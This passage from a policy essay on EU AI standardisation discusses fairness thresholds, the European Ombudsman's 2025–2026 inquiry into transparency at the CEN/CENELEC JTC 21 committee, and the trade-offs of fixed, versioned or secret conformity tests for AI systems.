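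Even the choice of measure can be political. Suppose one face recognition system has an error rate of 3% for each of four equally sized groups, and another has 1% for three groups and 9% for the fourth. Both average 3%, so a standard based on the average would rate them equally. A standard that compared the best and worst groups would favour the first system. But Gornet and Maxwell note that a slight change in the test can completely alter the result of such a comparison.

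Pouget and Zuhdi report that standard setters at CEN and CENELEC feel they have neither the expertise nor the authority to set thresholds for risks to fundamental rights. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), the European consumer organisations ANEC and BEUC call for a system in which legislators delegate no lawmaking to standards bodies. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged that including fundamental rights in a product safety law might appear to be "a new challenge" for standards.

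When a standard leaves out a threshold, the provider chooses one first, usually without publishing its reasons, and a judge sees the result only if someone sues. The objection to private bodies is reasonable, but omitting the threshold does not return the decision to parliament or the courts.

A public authority could set the threshold instead. Pouget and Zuhdi suggest that the Commission could require further investigation when a job evaluation system shows a consistent 20% disparity in scores between protected groups, and could set a lower threshold for access to medical services. This would partly answer Gornet and Maxwell's objection, because a disparity below the threshold, such as 15%, would not automatically be lawful. The four-fifths rule works in a similar way.

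The Commission could do this through common specifications. In February 2026, it said it had no plans to write any, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. Its specification for medical tests shows that it can set performance thresholds. Setting thresholds for discrimination would be harder, because there is less agreement about what to measure.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

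Corporate Europe Observatory took its concerns to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of the experts in JTC 21, along with minutes and working documents, and to ensure a better balance of interests. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025 with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, which noted that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

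The dispute is partly about the legal status of standards. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in disclosing four of them. The Commission accepts this for standards it has cited in the Official Journal, but argues that drafts and minutes have no legal effect and that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It also says it has no record of the experts' affiliations.

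The Commission describes standardisation as private, "market driven and consensus-based". It can check whether a standard meets the requirements of the law but may not interfere in the technical content. It also declined to apply the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, because they would exclude companies that provide AI systems and deprive the committee of their expertise. The need for expertise is a good reason to let those companies take part, but it doesn't justify keeping their names secret.

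The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness, which her office publicised two days later.

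Greater openness would help outsiders find out why a standard lacks a test, though it would not itself produce one. If the minutes showed that a committee had dropped a proposed limit after providers objected, that would support the explanation based on consensus. The technical explanation would look stronger if they showed that nobody could agree on how to measure the property.

### The case against fixed tests

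Some standards writers have good reason to leave out tests, because a fixed test can lock in methods that ought to change. Users of certified cryptographic modules already face this problem with security patches. A test for adversarial attacks could become outdated within months and still determine which products a company may sell.

One reply is to give the tests version numbers and update them separately from the standard. The standard would state the property and the rules for testing it, and a maintained library would contain the current attacks. Bisconti and Galisai propose regular updates of such libraries. But results from different versions are not directly comparable. If a system scores 90% on version 3 and its successor scores 85% on version 4, the new system may be worse or the new test may be harder. The testing body would have to run some systems on both versions to find out.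 It would also need a permanent budget, and providers would need to know which updates require retesting.

Fixed tests also encourage companies to train for the test. If the questions are public, a model can learn the answers without getting better at the task. NIST avoids this in cryptography by generating new inputs for every session. For AI, a testing body can keep some questions secret. Suppose a model answers 95% of 1,000 public questions correctly but only 78% of 200 secret questions of the same kind and difficulty. The margin of error for the secret questions is about six percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 17-point gap.

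Keeping the questions secret also creates problems. A provider that fails cannot check whether the answer key was wrong, so it needs an independent body to appeal to. Each attempt also reveals a little about the test, even if the provider learns only its score, so the testing body would have to limit attempts and replace the questions from time to time.

A more basic objection is that tests favour properties that are easy to measure. New York City's auditors calculated impact ratios but did not have to examine whether the tools identified good workers. Gornet and Maxwell expect companies to publish whichever fairness measure makes their system look best, and companies would gain credibility if that measure appeared in a standard.

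Sector profiles can reduce this problem by prescribing several measures and requiring providers to publish all of them. For instance, a hospital system that gains sensitivity by flagging every patient would fail on specificity. But a profile can include only properties that someone knows how to measure. To account for the others, a regulator can treat the test as a minimum. A system would have to pass it to be sold, and would still have to be audited and monitored in use. That would make it harder for a provider to present a good score on the properties that are easy to measure as evidence about the others.
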